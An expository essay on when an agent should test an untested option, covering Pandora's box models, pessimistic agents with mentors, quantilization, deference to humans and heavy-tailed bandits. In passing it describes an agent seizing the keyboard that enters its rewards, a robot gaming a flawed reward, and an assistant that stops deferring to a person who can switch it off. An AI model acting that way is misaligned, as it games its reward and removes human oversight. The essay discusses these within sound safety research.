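An agent that tests first can still be reckless about how much it spends on tests. Each additional flip adds only 1 to a box's expected payoff but doubles the length of the search. With a thousand flips, the policy is optimal in theory, but any real agent that followed it would use up all its resources opening boxes.

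### Taking an option without testing it

In Weitzman's model, Pandora must open a box before she can take it. Real agents can often take an option without testing it, and in the running example an agent would do better to take the untested option than to pay 20 to test it first.

Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, adds this possibility. With one untested option, the solution needs a second number, the *backup value* b, which satisfies

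E[max(b − X, 0)] = cost

The left side is the average amount by which the option falls short of b. If the known option's payoff is b or less, testing would save the agent too little in the bad cases to be worthwhile, so the agent should take the untested option without testing it. If the known payoff is at least the reservation price, the agent should keep the known option and not test the other. If the known payoff is between b and the reservation price, the agent should test.

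| Cost of the test | Take the untested option blind if the known option pays | Test if it pays | Keep the known option if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1.001 | between these | 999,000 or more |
| 9.99 | up to 10 | between these | 990,010 or more |
| 100 | up to about 100 | between these | 900,000 or more |
| 999 | up to 1,000 | never | 1,000 or more |

A test is worth most when the two options look equally good. Here that happens when the known option yields 1,000, which is the expected payoff of the untested one, and the test is then worth 999. The test will probably save the agent little if the known option yields far less, and probably won't change its choice if the known option yields far more. These figures are for an agent that maximises expected payoff. An agent that values payoffs differently would have different thresholds.

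When there are several untested options, being able to take one without testing it can change which one should be tested first. In one of Doval's examples, a student has offers from two schools and can visit each at a cost of 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. A student who had to visit a school before enrolling should start with A, which has the higher reservation price. But a student who can enrol without a visit should start with B. If B is worth 0, the student enrols at A without visiting it, and if B is worth 3, the student visits A and picks the better school. This plan is worth 2.625 on average, compared with about 2.56 for starting with A and 2.5 for enrolling at A immediately.

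Adding a third school can make the best order depend on what the student finds there, so no fixed list of priorities works in general. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, prove that computing the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case. They also give an efficient method that comes as close to the best expected payoff as one likes. Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, show that the best policy can be fairly simple, with the agent choosing two orders of inspection in advance and switching from one to the other at most once.

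Language-model agents face the same choice when they decide whether to run a check, look something up or ask a person before committing to an answer. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests them on a version of the problem in which exactly one box holds a prize of 1 and each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor. The best policy is to commit to a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check the most probable box. With two boxes at 0.7 and 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.8, committing immediately gives an expected reward of 0.7, while checking first gives 0.8. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy when its prompt stated the probabilities.

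Agents did worse when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. In a question-answering task, a model could answer from memory or accept a penalty to look up a source, so it needed to know how likely its memory was to be right. An agent that overestimates its own accuracy will test too little, even if it weighs the penalty perfectly. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618, meaning it differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues reduced this error to 0.029 by fitting a correction to past answers. Agents given such corrected estimates made better choices about when to look things up.

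### Learning which promises to believe

The methods described so far require the agent to start with a probability for each payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues use track records instead. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers a set of *hypotheses*, which are procedures for making those decisions. In each round, a hypothesis outputs one of the available options, its *recommendation*, and a reward, its *promise*. The agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. Rewards, promises and estimates all lie between 0 and 1.

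A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. It must not overestimate on average in the long run, which means that as the number of rounds T grows, the limit of

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward)

must not be above 0. By itself this is a weak requirement, because an agent that always estimates 0 meets it whatever it chooses.

The other condition, *coverage*, prevents the agent from dismissing hypotheses without evidence. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises a higher reward than the agent estimates. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and each test adds the actual reward minus the promised reward to the hypothesis's *record*. The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if this record falls without limit, which requires the agent to keep testing the hypothesis and the rewards to keep falling short of what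 was promised.

Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the earlier choice between a known amount and an unpredictable digit of π. In round t, the known amount is xₜ and the digit is the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. The agent should take the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known amount when xₜ is above 1/2. Three hypotheses show how the conditions lead the agent to choose this way.

| Recommendation | Promise | Average change in the record per test | Can the agent reject it forever? |
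|---|---|---|---|
| The known amount | xₜ | 0 | No |
| The digit | 0.49 | +0.01 | No |
| The digit | 0.6 | −0.1 | Yes |

Since the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis that promises xₜ, its estimate must be at least xₜ in all but finitely many rounds. The same reasoning applies to a promise of any number below 1/2, so in the long run its estimate is at least the larger of xₜ and 1/2. Because the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it also has to earn that much on average. If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent must average 0.6. Always taking the known amount gives only 0.5, and so does always taking the digit, so the agent has to switch between them.

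The same argument gives a guarantee when there is a known option. If some option always yields a reward of at least l, and the agent can identify it efficiently, then the agent's long-run average reward is at least l. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option with a promised reward of l. Because the option always yields at least l, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. The guaranteed amount may change from round to round, as long as the agent can compute it efficiently.

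This guarantee holds even when an untested option is a trap. In one example, a safe option pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. The second option looks better until the agent takes it. A hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a payoff of 1 is wrong in every test, so the agent learns to take the safe option in almost every round.

But the theory doesn't make an agent cautious about long shots. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for options with random payoffs, where the agent earns at least the average payoff in the long run. If an agent faced the running example repeatedly, with a fresh draw each time and payoffs divided by 1,000,000 to fit between 0 and 1, it would learn to take the untested option. The guarantees also don't cover any single round, because one bad choice has no effect on a long-run average. And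 the agent considers only the current round's reward, ignoring how its choice affects later rounds.

### Where the limit on rewards matters

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents can exist by constructing one that holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so it loses wealth when the reward is smaller than the bid.

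Every hypothesis starts with nothing and receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis number i in round t. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even one that has often failed can eventually accumulate enough to be tested again. But the allowance per round, summed over all hypotheses, shrinks towards 0. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance given to all hypotheses. With this schedule, that limit is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or an average of 0.012 per round.

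The proof uses the upper limit of 1 twice. First, suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, but the agent stops testing it. Its allowance then accumulates until its wealth reaches 1. No promise is larger than 1, so from then on it can bid its full promise, and it wins the auction the next time that promise exceeds the agent's estimate. This contradicts the assumption that testing stopped. Later, the proof has to show that the record of a hypothesis the agent keeps rejecting falls without limit. Whenever the agent rejects a hypothesis, that hypothesis has less wealth than it promises, and therefore less than 1. Its total allowance keeps growing, so it must have lost nearly all of it through broken promises.

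The limits also cap the cost of each test at 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues do not consider rewards without an upper limit, so what follows is an extension of their proofs. Even a finite limit weakens the guarantee if it is high. If payoffs can reach 1,000,000 and the agent divides them by that number, the known option's payoff of 10 becomes 0.00001. With the allowance above, the bound on average overestimation takes about 2.5 million rounds to fall to 0.00001. Until then, the bound does not guarantee that the agent earns anything from the known option. If payoffs can reach a billion, the wait is about 3.7 billion rounds.

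If payoffs have no upper limit, a hypothesis can promise more than the agent could reasonably estimate. Suppose a hypothesis recommends a worthless option and promises 2ᵗ⁺¹ in round t. No fixed amount of wealth covers all its promises, so the contradiction in the proof no longer follows in the same way. The agent can still lose little if the known option yields 10 in every round. It has to test the false hypothesis infinitely often, but it gives up only 10 per test and can test in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million rounds it has given up 60 out of a possible 10 million.

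No agent can meet both conditions if the known option's payoff also grows without limit. Suppose it pays 2ᵗ in round t, and an honest hypothesis promises exactly that. Because this promise is always kept, the agent's estimate must be at least 2ᵗ in all but finitely many rounds. If the agent stops rejecting the false hypothesis, its estimate must be at least 2ᵗ⁺¹, which is twice what any option pays. If it keeps rejecting the false hypothesis, it must keep testing it, and a test in round t loses 2ᵗ, more than the agent could have earned in all the earlier rounds together. Its average overestimation is then at least roughly 2ᵗ/t, which grows without limit. Testing less often does not help, because later tests lose more.

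## The case for keeping to the known option under uncertainty

*Pessimism* is a rule for choosing when an option is too expensive or too dangerous to test. The agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across all models that are still plausible, and takes the untested option only if its value by this measure is higher than the known payoff.

Suppose the agent has two plausible models of the untested option. Under one, the prize of 1,000,000 comes with probability 0.001, so the option is worth 1,000. Under the other, the prize never comes, so the option is worth 0. The agent judges the option by the lower value, so it keeps the known option, which is worth 10. It would do the same if the prize were 100 trillion, or if it had ten more models under which the prize was certain, because one plausible model would still value the untested option at 0.

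Pessimism deals with doubt about the model, so it protects an agent against false promises and bad estimates but does not prevent recklessness when the chances are known. If the agent were certain that the chance of the prize was 0.001, it would have only one model, and it would take the untested option for its expected value of 1,000. For the same reason, a pessimistic agent with unbounded utility would accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades if it fully trusted the stated probabilities.

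### Which models count

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an ideal agent whose choices depend on which models of the world it still considers plausible. The agent gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. At every step, it adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across that set is highest. Developers can use a similar rule when a language model picks among candidate replies by a learned score.

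Here is how β works with four models of the untested option.

| Model | Probability of the model | Chance of 1,000,000 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.00002 | 20 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.8, the agent considers models A and B. The lowest value for the untested option under these models is 100, so the agent takes it. With β at 0.9, the agent also considers C, and the lowest value falls to 20, but it still takes the untested option. With β at 0.99, it also considers D and keeps to the known option, which is worth 10. An agent that averaged over all four models would value the untested option at 627.

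So a designer who chooses pessimism still has to set a number, β, that determines which option the agent picks, just as a designer who bounds the utility function has to set its scale. A low β also leaves out the true model if the agent considers that model improbable. But considering every conceivable model makes the agent too pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier work on agents that maximise their worst-case return, and a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

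### Deferring to a mentor

A pessimistic agent avoids novelty, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose an action for it. At each step, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor.

1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
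2. It calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy.
3. It draws a positive random number Z and defers if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y is 0.

Suppose the agent defers when X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is 0.4 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.25 if X is 0.9, and with probability 0.05 if X is 0.5. Because the first step uses a random world-model instead of the worst one, the agent can still ask for help in response to a promising possibility that it would dismiss if it were reasoning pessimistically.

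Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as its mentor would, and that the probability of its asking for help falls towards 0. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and c is the initial probability of a second model divided by w. The second model matches the true one until E happens, after which the reward is 0 forever.

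The proof works because no observation can distinguish the two models before E happens, so their relative probability stays the same until then. If β is high enough, the second model therefore stays in the agent's set. That model gives any policy that causes E a value of 0, the lowest possible. The agent will choose another policy if one has a pessimistic value above 0, and otherwise defer.

With w at 0.01 and c at 0.1, the formula gives an upper limit on the risk of 10 when β is 0.99, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit falls to 0.1 when β is 0.9999 and to 0.01 when β is 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter point out that w would rise if the mentor chose every action for a long initial period. If w reached 0.9 and E had still not happened, a β of 0.9999 would limit the risk to about 0.001.

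The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it in advance, which is the main attraction of the result. But the theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that those models are rich enough to detect E. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that those the agent receives stay above some positive minimum. The results about performance and asking for help hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the agent needs. Nobody could run the agent with a realistic set of models, and the theorem does not rule out a catastrophe caused by the mentor.

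The result also applies to good events. Taking the untested option is an event that has never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid that option unless the mentor takes it first.

### Why losses need a limit

A worst case exists only if losses have a limit. Suppose the untested option loses 2 under the agent's first model, which has probability 1/2, 4 under the second, which has probability 1/4, 8 under the third, which has probability 1/8, and so on.

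| β | Models in the set | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 | −128 |
| 0.999 | 10 | −1,024 |
| 0.999999 | 20 | −1,048,576 |
| Every model included | Infinitely many | None |

Rejecting this option is easy at any β. But the agent may not have verified everything that could follow from taking the known option, even though it has verified that option's payoff. If its models also include arbitrarily large losses from the known option, neither option has a lowest value, and the rule cannot rank them. A β below 1 keeps the set of models finite, but raising β can change the ranking by adding a model with another disaster. A single model with heavy-tailed losses can also make an option's expected value minus infinity.

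Cohen and Hutter avoid this by making 0 the lowest reward, a limit their safety proof also needs. Without it, the second model could not give E the lowest possible value, and the agent might cause E in order to avoid an outcome that has an even lower value under another model.

Limiting gains is less urgent than limiting losses. If one plausible model gives the untested option a value of 0, the agent can ignore the prize under the other models, however large it is. But if every plausible model included a real chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble, the option's lowest expected value across the models would be infinite, and the agent would give up any finite payoff to play.

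### Quantilization

An agent can also stay close to familiar behaviour without listing models of what might go wrong. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced one such method, the *quantilizer*, developed by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted *base distribution* over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to its base probability.

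Suppose people facing the choice in the running example take the untested option one time in 1,000 and otherwise keep the 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the top 1% of this distribution, ranked by expected utility. The untested option has the higher expected utility, so it fills a tenth of that 1%, and the agent takes it 10% of the time. A larger prize would not change this figure, because the agent uses utilities only to rank the actions. If people never took the untested option, the agent would never take it either.

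No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose every action has some hidden cost, never below 0, that the agent's utility function leaves out. Weighting each cost by its probability and adding up gives

expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q

For q = 0.01 and a base expected damage of 0.000001, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 0.0001. The base figure could come from one action in a billion that does 1,000 units of damage. The quantilizer would choose that action at most once in ten million decisions on average. An agent that always picked the highest-utility action would choose it every time if an error in its utility function ranked it first.

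The guarantee requires a finite expected cost, but the cost itself can be unlimited. Suppose that under the base distribution, damage of 2ⁿ has probability 0.000001/4ⁿ for every positive whole number n. Losses can then be arbitrarily large, but the expected cost is only 0.000001, and the quantilizer's expected cost is again at most 0.0001. If the probabilities were 0.000001/2ⁿ instead, the expected cost would be infinite, like the expected payoff of the St Petersburg gamble, and no choice of q would make the bound finite. Quantilization can therefore handle unlimited losses, which worst-case planning cannot, as long as large losses are rare enough under trusted behaviour.

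*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines utility functions that leave out benefits as well as costs. Suppose 99% of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other 1% do hidden damage of 990. The average hidden effect is 0, so people's behaviour looks harmless overall. But if the damaging 1% have the highest estimated utility, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 chooses only those and loses 990 every time. When hidden benefits have no limit, they can mask any amount of damage, and Carey proves that only exact imitation of the base distribution then has a guarantee. A related forum post, *When to use quantilization*, calls it unrealistic to assume limits, since actions can bring astronomical benefits or harms. The designer can keep the original guarantee by estimating the expected damage without subtracting benefits. In this example the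 expected damage is 9.9, and the guarantee correctly allows for a loss of up to 990.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, giving each agent a flawed reward and human demonstrations. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned. The agent that maximised this reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the reward maximiser on all three tasks. However, they clearly beat an agent that only imitated the demonstrations on just the hopping task, and only at the strictest setting, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied in theory. This is weak evidence either way, because the agents learned from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

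Quantilizing is harder to apply to repeated decisions. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, with q = 0.01, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the factor to 100, but requires a trusted distribution over those plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers an efficient method for some repeated decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent.

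### Asking a person first

An agent that is unsure what an outcome is worth to a person can test the option by letting that person decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse an assistant that has learned a person's utility function from a sample of her choices. Its only goal is to maximise her utility. It can carry out a new act, keep to the status quo, or *defer*, in which case she either allows the act or switches the assistant off.

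| | Assistant has no uncertainty about her utility | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never makes mistakes | Deferring is as good as the better alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes makes mistakes | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected utility is at least as high as that of acting or doing nothing |

If consulting a person takes no time or resources and she never makes mistakes, an assistant can't lose by asking her. If she sometimes errs and the assistant has no doubt about which option is better, it will calculate that consulting her can only make the result worse. It will reach the same conclusion when it is wrong about the options, so it won't defer even though she might have corrected it. An ordinary neural network that outputs a single estimate of utility, with no measure of its uncertainty, therefore has no reason to defer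 to a fallible person.

Suppose the person in the running example can tell whether the million is there, and the assistant maximises expected payoff. Deferring to her is worth 1,009.99 if she never errs, compared with 1,000 for taking the untested option immediately. If she chooses wrongly 1% of the time, deferring is worth only about 999.9, so the assistant should act without her. Nearly all of that loss comes from the rare occasions when she mistakenly turns down the million. Such an error would be unusual in Benavoli and colleagues' main model, because people in it are less likely to make mistakes when one option is much better than the other.

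Asking may also have a drawback, such as taking up the person's time. An assistant with no uncertainty then never defers, even to someone who never makes mistakes, and an uncertain one defers only if the expected gain makes up for the drawback. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not penalise the assistant for asking.

They also show that the way developers collect preferences can make a consistent person look unreliable. Suppose she cares about both speed and privacy. Option A scores 10 for speed and 2 for privacy, and option B scores 4 and 7. She considers neither better overall, but the developers require her to choose. If she gives speed a weight of 0.5 one day and privacy the rest, she picks A. If she gives speed 0.4 the next day, she picks B. The assistant treats these reversals as mistakes, so it stops deferring if it is certain of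 her utility. If she is allowed to say that she cannot compare the options, and the assistant learns a separate utility for each thing she cares about, deferring is again never worse than the alternatives for a person who makes no mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a utility function from 30 noisy preferences. An assistant with a single best estimate never deferred, while assistants using each of three methods that represented uncertainty deferred in some cases. Because the simulations follow the theory's assumptions, they show that approximate methods can reproduce its results, but they don't show that real people fit the model.

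The theory requires the person to judge a new act reasonably well when the assistant proposes it. Cohen and Hutter warn that an overseer may not recognise that a sequence of actions would lead to disaster, even if the overseer would never have taken those actions. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action, as in their design, instead of approving or rejecting the agent's proposal.

### What a cautious agent may never learn

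The main objection to pessimism is that the agent may never find out that the untested option is better. Suppose that option pays 1,000 every time, and the agent faces the same choice 1,000 times. If it always takes the known 10, it earns 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. It also learns nothing about the untested option, so the model under which that option pays nothing never becomes less plausible, even though one trial would have refuted it.

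A strictly pessimistic agent won't even run a test. If testing reduces its payoff by 1 and the prize is not there, the agent ends up with 9 instead of the 10 it could have kept. The worst case therefore always counts against testing, whatever the agent might discover. Asking a fallible person has the same problem, because she might approve the untested option even if there is no prize.

Cohen accepts part of this objection. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, he writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to outperform people. He is unsure how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism that safety would require.

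One reply is that the mentor can explore for the agent. Take the four models from earlier, and suppose the mentor tries the untested option 1,000 times, with a fresh draw each time, and wins once.

| Model | Expected payoff | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 100 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 20 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

With β at 0.99, the agent now considers only models A and B. The lowest value has risen from 0 to 100, so the agent takes the untested option. Its level of pessimism, set by β, is unchanged, but evidence has ruled out the model that valued the untested option at 0. More generally, Cohen and Hutter prove that the predictions of all the models in the agent's set eventually converge on the truth for the policy the agent follows, though not necessarily for actions that neither the agent nor the mentor ever takes.

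If the mentor never tries the untested option, the agent may never learn its value. Cohen and Hutter prove that as the pessimism parameter β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided its models are rich enough to recognise such actions. The agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit these patterns. This would help the agent make better use of options people already use badly, but it would not help with options nobody has tried.

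Another reply is to make the agent pessimistic about only some questions. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an essay on how to build such agents, proposes training an agent inside a world-model that fits past data almost as well as the best available model but predicts low rewards wherever it can. If this model can plausibly predict a bad outcome for every action, the agent can't act. The essay therefore suggests making the agent pessimistic about, for example, whether it is lying, while letting it use ordinary probabilities for far-fetched dangers. With an untested option, a designer might make the agent pessimistic about possible harm but not about the size of the payoff. The agent could then run a small, harmless test, but the designer would have to know in advance which kinds of harm to include.

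Sometimes it is better for an agent not to find out what an untested option would do. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operator enters its rewards at a keyboard. The agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or on the number entered. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have a reason to seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that still considers both explanations plausible has much less reason to try, because seizing the keyboard would bring a low reward if satisfaction is what counts. Cohen and Hutter also cite Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, which proves that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment cannot behave safely.

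According to the essay, an agent that is too pessimistic to be useful fails gracefully rather than catastrophically. That is true when the known option is good enough to live with. But if an established drug has stopped working for a patient, the doctor can't assume that continuing with it is the safe choice.

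## Whether testing can settle an unbounded payoff

In the running example, a single test reveals the untested option's payoff. But many options have payoffs that vary from one use to the next, like a drug that helps most patients and harms a few. The agent then has to estimate the average payoff from a limited number of trials, and if payoffs are unbounded, there may be no number of trials that is enough. With unbounded payoffs, an agent can also foresee that even a perfectly accurate test will lead it to a worse choice, whatever the result. There may also never be a point at which the agent should stop testing.

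### What a sample can show

Suppose a known option always yields 10, and an untested option is then tried 1,000 times and yields exactly 20 each time. The new option might still have a 0.00001 chance of disaster on each trial. If the disaster has a payoff of −1,000,000, the option's average payoff is just under 10. If the disaster has a payoff of −100 million, the average is about −980. The 1,000 good results are almost no evidence against either possibility, because 1,000 trials would all miss such a disaster with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

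A million trials would almost certainly reveal this disaster, but they would have a 99% chance of missing one that was a thousand times rarer. If the rarer disaster were also a thousand times worse, it would lower the average payoff by the same amount.

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test avoids this problem if the agent knows only that the average is finite. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) applies this result to tests of whether an average exceeds some level. If such a test approves a bad option at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of its payoffs, then it also approves a good option at most 5% of the time, however good the option is. The agent could do as well by ignoring the data and approving 5% of options at random.

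*Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) contains a short proof of a closely related result, and the same steps work here.

1. Take any option whose average is above 10.
2. Make a bad copy of it that, with a tiny probability ε, replaces the usual payoff with a loss just large enough to bring the average down to 10.
3. In n trials, the bad copy has a chance of (1 − ε)ⁿ of never producing the loss. Its results then look exactly like those of the good option.
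4. The test may approve the bad copy at most 5% of the time, so it can approve the good option at most 5% / (1 − ε)ⁿ of the time.
5. However small ε is, some loss is large enough for step 2. As ε approaches 0, the limit in step 4 approaches 5%.

With 1,000 trials and ε at 0.00001, the limit is already 5.05%.

The theorem applies even when every expected payoff is finite. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists its three conditions on the set of distributions the agent considers possible. Each distribution must have a finite average, every number must be the average of at least one distribution in the set, and any mixture of two distributions in the set must also be in it. The set of all distributions with finite variance meets these conditions, so knowing that the variance is finite doesn't help without knowing how large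 it can be.

If payoffs are limited in only one direction, trials can limit the average only in that direction. For example, if payoffs never fall below 0 but have no upper limit, a rare disaster can't lower the average much, so trials can show that the average is above 10 but not that it is below 10. An option that has paid nothing in 1,000 trials might have a 0.00001 chance of paying a billion, which would make its average 10,000.

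| What the agent knows about payoffs | Can trials show an average above 10? | Can trials show an average below 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Never below 0 | Yes | No |
| Never above 100 | No | Yes |
| Always between 0 and 100 | Yes | Yes |

So if an agent's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unbounded, testing can give it good evidence for taking an untested option, but never enough to dismiss one.

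### What a known limit makes possible

When payoffs lie between two known limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of trials that is always enough. To get within a chosen error of the true average with 95% confidence, the agent needs about

1.84 × (range / error)²

trials. For payoffs between 0 and 100 and an error of 1, this is about 18,400. For payoffs between 0 and 1,000,000, as in the running example, the same error requires about 1.8 trillion trials. Even an error of 500, which would be enough to distinguish an average of 1,000 from one of 10, requires about 7.4 million. A very high limit therefore makes the question answerable in principle but may not help in practice.

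Some payoffs have no limit, but their extremes are rare enough that testing can still help. These cases fall between the bounded ones and the hopeless one, and researchers study them as *heavy-tailed bandit problems*. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. Its *regret* is how much less it earns on average than it would by always choosing the best option.

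*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) assumes that the agent knows an upper limit on a *moment* of the payoffs, meaning the average of |X|^(1+ε), where X is the payoff and ε is above 0 and at most 1. With ε = 1, this is the average squared payoff. Such a limit allows payoffs of any size but restricts how much rare ones can affect the average. For example, if the average squared payoff is at most 10,000, outcomes with a total probability of 0.00001 can change the average payoff by at most about 0.32. This rules out the disaster that lost 1,000,000 at that probability.

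The agent also needs a better estimate than the ordinary average, which one extreme payoff can ruin. Bubeck and colleagues analyse several *robust estimators*. One of them, the median of means, divides the trials into blocks, averages each block and takes the middle value of those averages, so one extreme payoff spoils only one block. But this method can also make the agent overlook a real prize. If an agent tries the untested option in blocks of 100, only about one block in ten will contain a win, and the median will almost certainly be 0. The agent needs the known limit on the moment to work out how far the estimate could be from the truth.

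When ε = 1, the agent's regret grows at about the same rate as with bounded payoffs, which Bubeck and colleagues call surprising. Learning is slower when ε is smaller, and they prove that no method can avoid this. The earlier gamble, which pays 2ⁿ with probability 3/4ⁿ, has a finite moment for every ε below 1, so their methods apply to it. The St Petersburg gamble has no such moment and no finite average to estimate.

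*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to multi-step tasks, where each action affects what the agent faces next. Its basic algorithm still requires the moment limit as an input.

### When nobody knows the limit

An agent can't reliably estimate the limit from its trials, because the limit depends on rare payoffs that the trials tend to miss. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agent that doesn't know u or ε cannot in general match the guarantees available to one that does.

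An agent that has seen mostly low payoffs from an option must keep trying it in case it has a rare, enormous one, and these trials are wasted if it doesn't. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) shows that if the agent knows that ε is 1 but not how large u is, its guaranteed regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. The paper also gives an algorithm that needs neither ε nor u.

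| ε | Trials needed to halve the error | Growth of regret if the agent knows u and ε | Growth of regret if it knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | T^0.50 | T^0.67 |
| 0.5 | 8 times as many | T^0.67 | T^0.78 |
| 0.1 | 2,048 times as many | T^0.91 | T^0.94 |

For every fixed ε above 0, regret per round approaches 0. But Genalti and Metelli prove that no algorithm can guarantee a single rate of convergence for all values of ε, so an agent that doesn't know ε can't calculate in advance how many rounds it will need.

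An agent that guesses the limit takes a different risk. The regret of standard algorithms grows only logarithmically with T, because they soon stop trying options that look poor. *Bandit algorithms* (Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2020) shows that every algorithm with such low regret fails for some distributions within a broad class, and that assuming the wrong spread of payoffs can be enough to cause failure. Algorithms whose regret grows slightly faster can avoid this failure.

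Another approach replaces the numerical limit with an assumption about the shape of the payoffs. Genalti and colleagues assume that, for the best option, large losses lower the average payoff at least as much as large gains raise it, wherever the cutoff for "large" is set. With this assumption, they nearly recover the original guarantees. The untested option in the running example violates it because its only large payoff is a gain.

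Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, propose a condition that allows many options with large gains. Take any rare group of payoffs with total probability p, and suppose the agent has seen none of them, which is likely until it has run about 1/p trials. The condition requires that

b ≤ a × √(p × v)

where b measures how much the missing payoffs raise the average, v measures the spread of the others, and a is a constant chosen in advance. In other words, the unseen part of the average must be no larger than a fixed multiple of the ordinary sampling error in what the agent has seen.

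The gamble that pays 2ⁿ with probability 3/4ⁿ meets the condition for p up to 1/8 if a is 3, because its common prizes vary a lot. The untested option in the running example fails it for every a. Without the million, all its payoffs are 0, so v is 0 while b is 999. Do and Nguyen prove that when the best option fails the corresponding condition, any strategy with a fixed budget for trying apparently inferior options has regret that grows like a power of T. They also show that no strategy can keep regret logarithmic in every case that meets the condition unless it is given the constants in advance.

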